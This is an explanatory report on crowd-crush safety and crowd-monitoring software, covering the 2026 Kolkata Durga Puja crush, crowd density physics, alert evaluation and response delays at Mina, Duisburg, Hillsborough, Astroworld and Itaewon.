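# How AI systems should act under time pressure in mass-gathering crowd safety

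## Crowd crushes, control rooms and what the software does

Crowd-monitoring software estimates crowd density, usually from camera images, and alerts a control room when the density reaches a set level or seems likely to. Cities, police forces and event organisers use it at festivals, pilgrimages and railway stations to try to prevent crowd crushes, in which the pressure of a packed crowd injures or kills people, usually because they cannot breathe. Control-room staff may have only minutes to act. A needless evacuation can put people in danger, but staff who see no alert may wrongly assume that the crowd is safe. The question is how the software should behave in those minutes and which decisions should stay with people.

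### The Kolkata crush of October 2026

On the evening of 17 October 2026, a crowd crush killed 19 people and injured 25 at the Chorbagan Sarbojanin pandal in north Kolkata. A pandal is a temporary structure that houses an image of the goddess Durga during the Hindu festival of Durga Puja. According to Maiti (2026), in *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede toll rises to 19; seven arrested*, thirteen of the dead were women and two were boys, aged five and 13.

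*Kolkata stampede* (Stephen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the sequence, drawing on witnesses, police and videos. In heavy rain, people inside the covered pandal did not want to leave, while people outside pushed towards the entrance for shelter, and the two groups met in narrow passages. One visitor, Sonu Pal, described everyone inside falling on each other. A video shows dozens of people stuck shoulder to shoulder in a covered, barricaded passage, some holding on to the walls to stay upright. In another, an announcer repeatedly urges people inside to get out and those outside to keep away, saying that the structure is collapsing. As of 18 October, investigators had not established whether that warning was true or whether it caused the crush.

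The police account changed over the following days. In Daily Pioneer's *Kolkata stampede* (2026), a senior officer first cited too few police and guards, narrow gates, a congested approach road and the announcement, and said that visitors trying to flee through the entrance may have made things worse. Eleven days later, the preliminary findings in Daily Pioneer's *Chorbagan stampede* (2026) placed the problem at the exit, where several women had gathered, some unwilling to let the rain spoil their clothes and make-up. The crowd grew, and the first person fell about 11 feet from the gate. Both accounts could be true, since a blocked exit fills a passage from the front while people keep arriving at the back, but anyone placing cameras would still want to know which gate mattered more. Several former Kolkata police officers had a broader complaint, which Hindustan Times' *Kolkata stampede* (2026)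 summarized as a lack of planning and bad space management.

The public evidence does not establish whether software was monitoring the site. The day after the crush, the state's chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari, visited the police control room at Lalbazar, the headquarters of the Kolkata police, and inspected live camera feeds from across the city. webindia123's *West Bengal CM Adhikari visits central control rooms to review crowd management* (2026) describes the feeds as "tracking footfall, transit corridors and crowd densities around major Puja Pandals". That could mean software counting people or officers watching screens, and it is unclear whether Chorbagan was one of the major pandals. Other projects in the city had different aims. The police were buying drones to keep festival traffic moving, according to an article on aerial surveillance in the Bengali newspaper Bartaman Patrika (2026).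 The Week's *Country’s oldest Metro corridor in Kolkata to switch to AI-powered CCTV network* (2025) describes AI cameras that were to alert trained operators to unusual crowd behaviour, but on a metro line.

Chorbagan is therefore no evidence for or against automated warnings, but it shows why a police force might want them. Kolkata had about 3,500 pandals that week, by Stephen's figure, so in a control room with a hundred operators, each would have had to watch 35.

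### How a crowd kills people who are standing up

Density is the number of people per square metre in a stated area, averaged over a stated time. A sheet of A4 paper covers one sixteenth of a square metre, so at 2 people per square metre each person has eight sheets of floor and can walk about without touching anyone. At 4, each person has four sheets, or a square half a metre on a side. This is cramped, but people can still shuffle and turn, and the risk is low. Moving gets difficult at about 5. At 6, each person has fewer than three sheets, bodies press together on every side, and many people can no longer choose where they go.

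At 8 people per square metre, each person has 0.125 square metres, the area of two sheets of A4 paper. An adult body takes up more than that. From above, it is roughly an oval 60 centimetres wide and 30 deep, with an area of about 0.14 square metres. If bodies were rigid, at most about 6.4 adults would fit in a square metre. A crowd of adults reaches 8 by twisting and squeezing together, which often compresses their chests.

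Breathing in requires the ribs to move outwards and the diaphragm to move down. Enough steady pressure on the chest and back prevents both. The victim's oxygen level falls, they lose consciousness, and if the pressure continues they die. The medical term is compressive asphyxia. The surrounding bodies can hold the victim upright the whole time, so to a steward a few metres away, or on an overhead camera, they look like anyone else standing in the crowd.

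People on the ground die in a similar way. In a very dense crowd, people partly lean on each other, so when one person falls, the neighbours lose their support and the pressure from behind tips them into the gap. Those at the bottom cannot breathe under the weight. Pal's description of people falling on each other fits this pattern, and so does the police's interest in where the first person fell. Neither account gives a medical cause for the deaths.

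The people adding the pressure usually don't know it. Someone at the back of a queue feels a little slack ahead and steps forward, and the force builds up at the front, where they can't see it. Outlook India's *When Crowds Turn Deadly* (2026) notes that bottlenecks can leave people unable to control their own movements. Police on platforms or horseback have long watched for what people at the back can't see, and cameras now help them do it. Some signs, such as the involuntary jolting motion that researchers call crowd turbulence, appear only when a crowd is already very dangerous.

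Most newspapers that covered Chorbagan called it a stampede. Researchers mostly avoid the word because it describes animals running from a threat, and a crowd at 6 people per square metre has no room to run. Keith Still, a professor of crowd science, has said that he knows of no case in which a stampede caused mass deaths; in his view, people panic because they are dying. Edwin Galea, a professor of fire safety engineering, objects that the word blames the victims for what is nearly always poor planning or control by the authorities. *All accountable in stampede nation* (Banerjee, 2026) also calls Chorbagan a "crowd crush" and argues against blaming crowds. The choice of word affects how people respond. Someone who thinks density causes the deaths will check the gates, but someone who blames panic will try to keep the crowd calm, perhaps by keeping it uninformed.

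India's official statistics, which use the term "stampede", are hard to interpret. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) gives 424 recorded incidents in 2015, 6 in 2022 and 25 in 2024, while yearly deaths stayed between 147 and 480. Because incidents varied seventyfold and deaths only threefold, the swing in incidents seems to reflect changes in what officials recorded more than changes in what crowds did. The counts are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often a warning system should go off.

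### Who has to act

At most large events, the people closest to the danger are stewards, volunteers, private guards and police officers. They can see a few metres around them and report by radio. In the control room, operators watch the camera feeds and receive alerts, but they seldom have the authority to close a gate. A commander has that authority and can order measures such as holding people at an entrance or stopping the event.

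There are often several commanders. The organiser typically runs the gates, the police run the street outside, and a railway company may decide whether the next train stops. They need one another's agreement because each one's remedy causes problems for another. If the organiser shuts an entrance, for example, the queue backs up onto a road that the police are trying to keep clear.

The arrests at Chorbagan give some idea of who ran the crowd there. Maiti names the secretary and vice-president of the puja committee, a man who helped build a bamboo structure, two men who worked on crowd management (one of whom also checked VIP passes) and two private security supervisors. The police were there too, with their own hierarchy running from the local station up to Lalbazar. In September, Lalbazar had told stations to devise strategies against overcrowding at pandals, according to Sangbad Pratidin's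 *পুজো মণ্ডপে অতিরিক্ত ভিড় সামাল কীভাবে?* (2026). The state police also had a separate traffic control room across the city.

Much of the investigation is about whether information got through this structure. Police are asking whether word of the congestion reached the administration in time and whether poor coordination between agencies slowed the response, Daily Pioneer reported. The private security firm had portable radios, and investigators want to know where its staff were, whether anyone alerted them and what they then did. A 2014 guide from India's National Disaster Management Authority had already listed poor coordination between organisers and authorities among the conditions that create danger, Outlook India notes. The state's first response also focused mostly on staffing and entrances. It deployed nine senior officers with experience of puja crowds and moved to scrap VIP entrances,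 according to The New Indian Express' *Kolkata stampede casts shadow over Durga Puja as Bengal orders safety overhaul* (2026).

### One alert, from camera to order

Take an invented example: a covered passage 3 metres wide and 10 metres long, leading to an exit gate, with a camera above it.

1. The software measures. It estimates 120 people in the picture and divides by the 30 square metres of floor, which gives a density of 4. In Mumbai, police ran this kind of count on feeds from hundreds of cameras and 16 drones at a festival beach, Free Press Journal reported.
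2. The software compares the result with a threshold that people chose beforehand, and may also forecast. If 90 people a minute enter the passage and 60 leave, it gains 30 people a minute, or 1 per square metre. It will reach 6 in two minutes. Gujarat's police had software that both estimated density and predicted further arrivals for a 2025 procession, according to OECD's *Gujarat Police Deploy AI Surveillance to Prevent Rath Yatra Stampede Risk* (2025).
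3. The software sends an alert to an operator, ideally with the place, the density, the time and the picture. NITI Aayog's *Sentinels in the System*, a page from the Indian government's policy think tank, describes density thresholds that triggered alerts at religious events in Varanasi, and systems that escalate automatically to a city's command centre.
4. The operator looks at the picture, perhaps radios a steward at the gate, and then either dismisses the alert or takes it to the commander. Here the software mainly determines which picture the operator sees first. That is a lot of influence in a room like the one in The Bridge Chronicle's *Pune Police Use 400 AI CCTV Cameras, Data Analytics for Ganeshotsav* (2025), where no one could study every feed.
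5. The commander decides, say, to hold people at the entrance, and the order goes back down by radio to the stewards, and across to the police if the queue will spill into the street. The software keeps measuring, so that the commander can see whether the passage is emptying.

The averaging in the first step can hide the danger. If 48 of those 120 people stand in the 6 square metres nearest the gate, the density there is 8 people per square metre, while the other 24 square metres are at a comfortable 3 and the whole passage still averages 4. A fall 11 feet from an exit, as at Chorbagan, would be in the kind of small area where a whole-passage average can hide a high density.

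The software handles most of the first three steps but little of the last two, the subject of many of the Chorbagan investigators' questions. A good density reading that night might have saved lives, but only if someone had received it, believed it and had the authority to act on it.

### Counting good and bad alerts

Mumbai's police credited their system with preventing "stampede-like situations", and it may have done so. But most festival evenings pass without a crush anyway, so an uneventful night is weak evidence that the software worked. Judging it fairly requires comparing its alerts with what the crowd actually did.

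In an invented example, fifty cameras each record a festival for 200 ten-minute periods, or 10,000 camera-periods in total. Reviewers later watch the recordings and mark each camera-period as dangerous or not.

| | Dangerous condition | No dangerous condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 32 |
| No alert, or alert too late | 2 | 9,958 |

The 32 are false alarms, in which the software raised an alert but the condition it reported was absent. The 2 are missed events, dangerous conditions that the software did not flag in time. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Recall is the share of dangerous events that the software flagged in time, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. An operator at this festival would see that four in five alerts were wrong and might well start ignoring the alerts, even though the software had caught most of the real dangers.

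Accuracy, which vendors and governments like to publish, is much less useful. The software in the table was right in 9,966 of 10,000 cases, or 99.7%. Software that never raised an alert would have been right in 9,990 cases, or 99.9%, but would have missed every dangerous event. NITI Aayog's page gives an accuracy above 85% for detecting anomalies, chiefly abandoned objects and motion violations. Without the underlying counts, readers cannot tell how many alerts were false or how many events the systems missed. If alerts include a probability, they can also be tested for calibration, meaning that events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time.

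The table also has to account for lead time, the time between an alert and the moment the danger begins. Say the passage becomes dangerous at 8:16 and the alert arrives at 8:10, a lead time of six minutes. If the operator needs one minute to check the picture and two to reach the commander, and the order takes another minute to get to the entrance, the crowd has two minutes left to thin out. An alert at 8:13 would be just as accurate, but the order would reach the entrance at 8:17, and the reviewers should count the event as missed.

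## How a dense crowd becomes lethal and which signs come first

A place becomes overcrowded when people arrive faster than others leave. Planners can compare the two rates in advance, but the number of people who can get through a passage depends on how full it already is.

### Why a packed passage lets fewer people through

Flow is the number of people who cross each metre of a line per second. It equals density times speed. If a crowd with 2 people per square metre walks at 0.6 metres per second, 1.2 people cross each metre of the line every second.

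Speed falls as density rises, because people need room to take a step. Johansson, Helbing and colleagues (2008), in *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety*, give a formula that the transport researcher Ulrich Weidmann fitted to measurements of pedestrians:

speed = 1.34 × (1 − exp(−1.913 × (1/density − 1/5.4)))

Here 1.34 metres per second is the speed of someone walking freely, and 5.4 people per square metre is the density at which the formula brings everyone to a halt. It gives these values:

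| Density (people per m²) | Speed (m/s) | Flow (people per metre of width per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 63 |
| 1.75 | 0.70 | 73 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 11 |

As density rises from 1 to 2 people per square metre, walking speed drops by less than half, so the flow still increases a little. From 2 to 4, speed drops by about three quarters, so the flow halves.

Suppose 150 people a minute arrive at a passage 3 metres wide. At a density of 3 people per square metre, about 180 people a minute can get through, so the passage clears. At 4 people per square metre, only about 113 can, so it keeps filling. A short blockage, such as a gate closed for a minute, may be enough to raise the density from 3 to 4. Reopening the gate will not then empty the passage unless someone also reduces the number of people arriving.

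### Three kinds of motion at Mina

The formula describes people walking at ordinary densities. The best-known evidence on higher densities comes from Mina, near Mecca, where pilgrims on the Hajj throw stones at pillars. On 12 January 2006, a crush near the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge, which led to the pillars, was one of the worst in the pilgrimage's history. A camera on a 35-metre pole was filming the spot where it began.

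For *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* (2007), Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen used software to track the pilgrims' heads in 45 minutes of this video. Until 11:53 the crowd moved forward smoothly. Then the flow fell below 0.8 people per metre per second, and stop-and-go waves began. These waves arise when several people compete for the same gap. Whoever steps into it leaves a new gap behind, so people advance in bursts while the gaps travel backwards through the crowd. The waves continued for more than 20 minutes.

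The density kept rising, and at 12:19 the motion changed again, this time to crowd turbulence. People were so tightly packed that the crowd moved them against their will in every direction, including backwards. Some people stumbled, and those behind could not stop. Anyone who did not get up quickly became an obstacle for others, and the area of fallen people grew. The accident began about ten minutes after the turbulence.

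All this happened on flat, nearly open ground in front of an entrance 44 metres wide, with no significant stream of people coming the other way. Pilgrims merging from different directions were enough to create a bottleneck. The crowd never stopped completely, and people were still moving on average even where the local density reached 10 people per square metre. But above a local density of 6, the local flow fell to a third or less of its earlier value.

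The researchers noticed the changes when they played the video at ten times normal speed. They thought that watching in real time was a poor way to find dangerous spots.

### Crowd pressure

Helbing and colleagues also wanted to measure where and when a crowd was becoming dangerous. Density was little help because almost the whole view was dense for a long time, so they defined "crowd pressure" as density times the variance of velocity. The variance is the average squared difference between individual velocities and their mean, so it is large when people near one another move at different speeds or in different directions. Crowd pressure has a unit of 1/s² because the square metres in density and variance cancel. At Mina, turbulence began when crowd pressure passed 0.02/s², and the accident began when it peaked.

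Two crowds with the same density, 6 people per square metre, can have very different crowd pressures. In one, everyone shuffles forward at nearly the same speed, and velocities typically differ from the mean by 0.03 metres per second. The variance is 0.03² = 0.0009, so the crowd pressure is 6 × 0.0009, or about 0.005/s². In the other, people jolt about, and velocities typically differ from the mean by 0.1 metres per second. The variance is 0.01, so the crowd pressure is 0.06/s², three times the threshold.

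Despite its name, crowd pressure does not measure the force on anyone's chest. Helbing and colleagues thought the two probably rise together on average. But if people are wedged against a wall and nobody can move, the variance in their velocities is close to zero, and so is the crowd pressure, even if some of them cannot breathe.

The evidence for the threshold is also limited. The researchers derived it from the same video in which it appears to work. Their only comparison was with the same place in 2005, when crowd pressure stayed lower and no accident occurred. Their map of crowd pressure identifies the area where people fell, but it averages pressure over the whole 45 minutes, including the turbulence, so staff watching at noon would not have had it.

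Johansson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, added that the threshold depends on how widely the software averages its measurements, and possibly on the kind of crowd, so anyone using it elsewhere would have to recalibrate it. They proposed that staff watch sped-up video, perhaps with crowd pressure overlaid, instead of relying on an automatic alarm, and that they act at the latest when stop-and-go waves appear.

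### The circling crowd in Pamplona

Many dense crowds are not trying to go anywhere. At noon every 6 July, more than 5,000 people pack a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the crowd from surrounding buildings in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The festival let them study a very dense crowd repeatedly without a disaster.

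In the hour before noon, the average density rose steadily to almost 6 people per square metre, with patches as high as 9. When it reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, about half an hour before the opening, groups of hundreds of people began to drift together in rough circles. Each turn took about 18 seconds, some clockwise and others anticlockwise. No music or other signal set the rhythm, and people in the densest crowd seemed to be protecting themselves rather than pushing on purpose. Such a group can weigh more than 10 tonnes, which is dangerous for anyone between it and a wall.

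The researchers explain the circles with a model in which the walls push the crowd back like a spring. People's feet drive them along with the crowd's motion, but people also react against that motion, which keeps turning the direction of the drive, and the crowd follows. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) instead simulates people whose legs and bodies repeatedly fall out of balance and recover. This simulation also produces circles, at about 12 seconds a turn, so the cause is not settled.

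The time the Pamplona crowd took to circle once was roughly proportional to the width of the space that confined it. When security staff split the crowd after the opening, the two halves circled faster.

Gu and colleagues propose monitoring live video for this rhythm as a warning sign. The software would only have to measure how patches of the image shift, without finding or following individual heads. The rhythm becomes detectable while people are still moving less than a body's width. It takes time to establish, though. The researchers tracked its onset in three-minute stretches of video, each long enough for about ten turns.

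The sign appeared in all four years and no crush followed. An alert for "uncontrolled mass motion" would have been correct each time, while one for an imminent crush would have been a false alarm.

The absence of circling doesn't show that a crowd is safe either. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee pointed to experiments that found no circling with up to 600 people in a 10-by-10-metre area, or 6 people per square metre. The researchers agreed that dense crowds "do not have to oscillate". The Pamplona crowd itself goes still when the mayor appears on the balcony. The researchers also saw no reason to expect their results to apply to every moving crowd, or to crowds with people going in several directions.

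Pamplona also provides a check on the threshold from Mina. A person who circles a one-metre-wide path every 18 seconds moves at about 0.17 metres per second. If different groups are at different points in their circles, the velocity variance is about 0.03 m²/s², and at 6 people per square metre the crowd pressure is about 0.18/s². That is nine times the Mina threshold, yet the crowd came to no harm. The figure is rough, and different averaging would change it, but it suggests that an alarm set to the Mina threshold might sound at Pamplona every July.

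Measurement error is another problem. At 6 people per square metre, a crowd reaches the Mina threshold when velocities typically differ from the mean by only about 6 centimetres per second. Even with good cameras and a clear view, each velocity measurement in Pamplona had an error of 5 to 10 centimetres per second.

Gu and colleagues also argue that the crowd's motion in the 2010 Love Parade disaster was regular rather than turbulent. They did not reanalyse the Mina video, in which people were trying to move forward, so there may be more than one kind of dangerous motion. Crowd pressure rises with either kind, but software that looks for rhythmic motion would miss irregular jolting.

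### How fast a push travels

A single push can cross part of a crowd in seconds. In *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people*, Feldmann and Adrian (2023) lined up five volunteers on mats and pushed the last one in the back with a punching bag. They measured each push in newton-seconds, the unit of momentum, and 100 newton-seconds is about the momentum of a 70-kilogram person walking at normal speed.

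When the five volunteers stood without gaps, even weak pushes moved all of them. Moving everyone took more than 75 newton-seconds when they stood an elbow's length apart, and about 90 at arm's length. A push of 100 newton-seconds travelled at about 2.3 metres per second when people had their arms down and 3.1 when they had them up, because people with raised arms were already touching the person in front and passed the push on sooner. Each additional 10 newton-seconds added 0.12 metres per second. If a push kept going at 2.3 metres per second, it would cover 10 metres in just over four seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to intervene.

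The volunteers rated elbow distance the most dangerous spacing, although it was not the tightest. The researchers suspect that this distance left people enough room to pick up speed but too little to recover their balance. The experiment covered only 97 pushes, on eight people in a single row, and a real crowd can also pass a push sideways. But the results suggest that the risk of falling may not rise steadily with density.

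### What people could see at the Love Parade

On 24 July 2010, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured on the way to and from the Love Parade, a dance music festival in Duisburg, Germany. Visitors reached the site through a tunnel and up a ramp 26 metres wide. Many also left that way, although the organisers had set aside a second ramp as an exit.

The plans contained a warning, because the organisers expected more people than the main ramp could carry. According to Helbing and Mukerji (2012), in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, they expected 90,000 people to arrive and 55,000 to leave between 5 and 6 p.m., a total of 145,000. At the peak flow in the table above, the main ramp could carry about 115,000 people an hour if nothing stood on it, but fences, vehicles and a food stand did. The second ramp should have taken some of the load, but hardly anyone used it.

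Yet this arithmetic did not predict the crush, which happened before 5 p.m., after flows during the afternoon had been 30 to 50% below the plan. The festival area at the top was not overcrowded either.

A jam began at the top of the ramp at about 2:15 p.m. *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd* (Sieben and Seyfried, 2023) reconstructs what followed, drawing on a court expert's report. The opening there was 28 metres wide instead of the planned 45, which earlier reconstructions had not taken into account. Music trucks passed close by, and some visitors stopped to watch them.

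Those in charge could see the jam and tried to clear it. Security staff urged people to move along with the trucks. Shortly before 4 p.m. the entrances closed temporarily, and police formed three cordons, one on each side of the tunnel and one across the ramp. But crowds were pressing against the closed entrances. The western entrance reopened at 4:02, and the tunnel cordons gave way at about 4:15 and 4:20. The ramp cordon, which stood between people trying to get in and people trying to get out, gave way at about 4:24. The two streams blocked each other. The deaths occurred in the lower part of the ramp, away from the original jam.

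An alert about the top of the ramp would therefore have added little to what staff already knew. An alert about the lower part, soon after 4 p.m., might have been more useful, because the measures against the jam at the top were helping to create another one there. But it would still have had to reach the right people. According to the organiser, when the crowd manager tried to get police support earlier that afternoon, the officer responsible for contact with the police had no working radio or mobile phone.

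Video analysis years later found the same rhythmic circling in the Duisburg crowd as in Pamplona. Gu and colleagues had only two usable clips, of 102 and 25 seconds. They could estimate density from only one image, in the shorter clip, at 8 ± 1 people per square metre. The circling crowd was about 11 metres across, so by the relation from Pamplona each turn should have taken about 9 seconds, and the shorter clip would contain fewer than three turns. The clips support the idea that the same motion can occur in a disaster, but they don't show when it began or whether it would have given anyone time to act.

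Cameras could not show much of what was killing people. In statements by 136 of the roughly 900 witnesses from the lower ramp, Sieben and Seyfried found 61 mentions of breathing problems, 60 of fainting, 55 of waves in the crowd and 34 of people piling up. The deadliest combination seems to have been a fall, often after someone had fainted, followed by a wave that pushed others on top. An overhead camera mostly records heads, and one witness said even people close by could not see whether anyone was lying on the ground.

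### Comparing the signs

| Sign | How early it appeared | Can an ordinary camera measure it? | Events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam or falling flow, with stop-and-go waves | More than 30 minutes before the accident at Mina; the Duisburg jam began about two hours before the crush | Usually, and staff can look for waves in speeded-up video | Mina for the waves, Duisburg for the jam |
| High crowd pressure | About 10 minutes before the accident at Mina | Only with a steep, sharp view that allows precise velocity measurements | One disaster, and one year without an accident at the same place |
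| Circling rhythm | About 30 minutes before the opening in Pamplona, where no crush followed; unknown at Duisburg | Probably, given several minutes of steady video | One disaster, from two short clips, and four festivals without a crush |

For crowds that are trying to move, falling flow is the most useful of these signs. It came earliest, there is a clear reason why it leads to higher density, and staff can look for it without special software. It is less useful for a standing crowd, which may have almost no flow to begin with. In Pamplona, local speed and local density were not correlated. The circling rhythm is the better candidate for standing crowds, although it is a reason to look closely, not proof of an emergency. Crowd pressure may help to show which part of a dense crowd is worst, but ten minutes' warning is late. None of the three would reliably show that people are suffocating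 in a motionless crowd.

### Why no single density marks the start of danger

Crowds of the same density can behave very differently, so a density limit, though much simpler, would not reliably separate safe crowds from dangerous ones. At about 6 people per square metre, the volunteers in the experiment stood quietly and the Pamplona crowd circled without disaster. People died at Mina, where the average density rarely exceeded 6.

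Part of the difference comes from averaging, because the densest spots at Mina had roughly twice the average density. Body size matters too. Johansson and colleagues fitted the shape of Weidmann's curve to data from several places and found that the density at which movement would stop ranged from 5.55 people per square metre in one data set to 10.79 at Mina. They attributed the higher densities at Mina largely to the pilgrims' smaller bodies.

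The risk also depends on what people are doing and for how long. Two opposing streams can lock together at a density that would be manageable if everyone were walking the same way. People who have stood for hours in the heat without food or water are more likely to faint. Most dense crowds do not end in accidents, and the triggers of many accidents remain unclear (Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi, 2025, *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*).

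A density limit is still useful for deciding when to stop letting people in. Johansson and colleagues recommend keeping large crowds below 3 to 4 people per square metre, which leaves some room for denser patches. But passing that limit does not mean a crush has begun. The crowd in Pamplona reached 4 people per square metre about half an hour before the festival opened, and the celebrations went ahead.

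## How many minutes there are and what can be done in them

A density limit helps only if staff still have time to act when the crowd reaches it. That time depends on the current density and how fast it is rising, as crowd-safety researcher Ruggiero Lovreglio explains in Massey University's *How data-based tools can prevent crowd crushes* (2023).

### A space that fills in minutes

In a hypothetical example, 600 people stand in 200 square metres, a density of 3 people per square metre. Every minute 200 people enter and 80 leave, so the space gains 120 people, or 0.6 per square metre. The density reaches 5 people per square metre after 3.3 minutes and 7 after 6.7 minutes.

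If the software raises an alert at a density of 5 and the density keeps rising for another six minutes, it will go up by 3.6, to 8.6. Lovreglio puts the critical range, in which people lose control of their movements, at 8 to 10. The rise might slow before then because newcomers would have trouble squeezing in, but a packed exit would also let fewer people out.

To stop the rise at a chosen limit, the alert has to come earlier:

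alert density = limit − (rise per minute × response time)

With a rise of 0.6 per minute, the formula gives these alert densities:

| Limit (people per m²) | 3-minute response | 6-minute response | 10-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | Before anyone arrives |
| 6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

A team that needs six minutes to act and wants to keep density below 5 would need an alert at 1.4, when people can still walk about freely. At a busy festival, that alert might sound all evening. The software could forecast density instead, but not from measurements of the space alone. Even if the alert came at the start of the example, at a density of 3, the team's response would take effect only at 6.6. The software would need earlier information about the people on their way, such as a count of passengers leaving a railway station.

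A higher threshold can work where a space fills slowly. Seoul's safety plan for Halloween 2026 provided for automatic alerts to control rooms at 5 to 6 people per square metre, according to *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리* (김, 2026). If the space in the example gained only 20 people a minute, an alert at 5 people per square metre would take effect when the density reached 5.6.

After the density stops rising, it takes time to come down. If stewards close the entrance completely and 80 people a minute leave, the density falls by 0.4 a minute, so it takes nine minutes to get from 8.6 back to 5.

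### Where the minutes go

A response has five stages: detection, checking, decision, deployment and effect. In the example, the six minutes start with the alert. As with the covered passage, it takes four minutes to check the picture, get a decision and close the entrance, and people who had already passed the entrance keep arriving for two more. Detection adds its own delay before the alert. If the software averages density over the last two minutes, its figure reflects the crowd about a minute ago, when the density was 0.6 lower.

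People can be slow to detect a crush even from a few metres away. On 15 April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough, a football stadium in Sheffield, England, killed 97 people. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, published a report on it in 2025. According to the IOPC's *2.40pm–3.15pm*, the crush in the standing pens became much worse at about 2:55 p.m. A constable in front of one pen later told an inquiry that he had seen no signs of overcrowding. When a gate in the fence burst open at 2:57, he shut it. It reopened within a minute, and by 2:59 all the gates in the fence were open. Detection and deployment together took about four minutes, even though officers were already standing at the gates.

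Checking can also give the wrong answer. At the Astroworld music festival in Houston in November 2021, a crush killed ten people during Travis Scott's set. According to police documents reported by the television station KVUE, a contractor warned that staff were pulling unconscious people over the rail, but a security director later said she had checked and not seen this. Around 9 p.m., a police officer radioed for someone to stop the concert.

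At 9:38 the promoter agreed to cut the show short, and Scott left the stage at 10:13, according to The Texas Tribune's *Someone’s going to end up dead* (2023). The decision had taken 38 minutes, and carrying it out took another 35. The timeline from ABC13, a Houston television station, differs by only a minute. Better detection would have saved little of that time, because most of it passed after an officer had recognised the danger and asked for the right measure.

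Deployment was also slow at the Love Parade. According to Sieben and Seyfried, the police and the crowd manager decided at around 3:30 p.m. to close both entrances, but staff didn't close them until about 3:55.

All three events ended in deaths, and inquiries rarely reconstruct events where someone closed a gate in time, so the delays are a poor guide to the typical response. But an organiser who hasn't timed the stages has no good reason to assume that six minutes will be enough.

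### The warnings at Itaewon

On 29 October 2022, a crowd crush killed 159 people during Halloween celebrations in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. It happened in an alley barely 4 metres wide that runs uphill from near the subway station. People had been calling the police about the crowds since early evening. The times below come from transcripts that Reuters published and from accounts of the police investigation in Khaosod English's *S. Korean Police Seek Manslaughter Charges Over Deadly Crush* (2023) and Philippine News Agency's *Probe into Itaewon crush wrapped up*.

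| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:34 p.m. | First call: people going up the alley from the station are meeting people coming down, and a club queue is in the way |
| 8:09 and 8:33 p.m. | Two callers report people falling; the second has a video |
| 8:53 to 9:10 p.m. | Five calls in 17 minutes; one caller asks for one-way traffic |
| About 9 p.m. | People in the alley can no longer control where they go |
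| 9:51, 10:00 and 10:11 p.m. | The last three calls; there is screaming during the last |
| About 10:15 p.m. | Someone falls, and four more falls follow behind; the density is about 8 people per square metre |
| 10:25 p.m. | The density is between 9 and 11; people at the top have kept pushing down for ten minutes, unaware of the falls |

The first call came three hours and 41 minutes before anyone fell. In an alert that would be hard to improve, the caller named the alley, explained why it was filling up and suggested that police let people out before letting more in.

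Some callers were on nearby streets rather than in that alley, and the person answering asked each of them for an exact location. When one caller said the problem was the whole street, the person answering asked them to be more specific. An exact location is useful for sending a patrol car to a fight, but here the number of calls from the same few streets was itself a warning. The calls stopped for 41 minutes after 9:10, which was not a sign that conditions had improved.

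The Asia Business Daily's *No Security Deployed in Itaewon Due to Presidential Office Rally Management* summarizes the South Korean government's October 2025 audit of the response. The Itaewon police box, a small local station, was told to respond to all 11 calls but sent officers only once. For the other ten, staff falsely recorded that officers had gone out and dealt with the matter. Daum's earlier *Emergency calls warned police of tragedy hours before* says officers went out after four of the calls. The audit is probably the better source, since its team examined the agencies themselves. If it is right, a commander who checked the log that evening would have seen calls marked as resolved when no officers had gone out.

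The audit also found that hardly anyone was available to send. The police had concentrated their crowd-control units on rallies near the presidential office and deployed none in Itaewon. They had written a crowd plan for Halloween in 2020 and 2021 but not in 2022. The 137 officers in the district were looking mainly for drugs and violent crime, although the police expected more than 100,000 people that weekend. At the district office, two of the five people on duty in the situation room were out removing flyers from a wall. A colleague who took calls about the crush did nothing until the interior ministry sent an alert. The government sought disciplinary action against 62 officials, 51 of them from the police.

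*Itaewon tragedy hearing turns emotional as survivor recounts horror, police trade blame* (Lee, 2026) describes a public hearing in March 2026 at which each level of the police blamed another. An officer from the local station said that the calls were meant for the whole organisation and that the Seoul control room had the main responsibility. The former head of that room said it could not know what was happening unless officers on the street reported it, although the callers had dialled 112, the emergency number his room was responsible for.

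A camera with density software might have helped him by showing the alley without anyone having to report from it. But the police already had 11 warnings, several more specific than a density reading.

### What each measure does to the crowd

Staff can reduce the pressure in several ways. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume people and equipment are already in place.

| Measure | How soon it can work | Can staff undo it? | Where the danger can move |
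|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or close an entrance | A minute or two, plus the time it takes for people already past it to arrive | Yes, but a waiting crowd may surge in | The queue outside |
| Make a route one-way | A few minutes; much longer if staff first have to get through a packed crowd | Slowly | The far end, where everyone now comes out |
| Open an exit or gate | Seconds, unless people are wedged together | Hardly, once people are pouring through | Wherever those people go next |
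| Have trains skip a station | From the next train whose driver gets the order | Yes, within minutes | Neighbouring stations, and the street if people can't get home |
| Stop a show | Seconds to cut the sound, longer for the crowd to thin out | A pause, yes; a cancellation, hardly | Exits and stations, if everyone leaves at once |
| Address the crowd | Seconds, with working loudspeakers | No | The route that the message sends people to |

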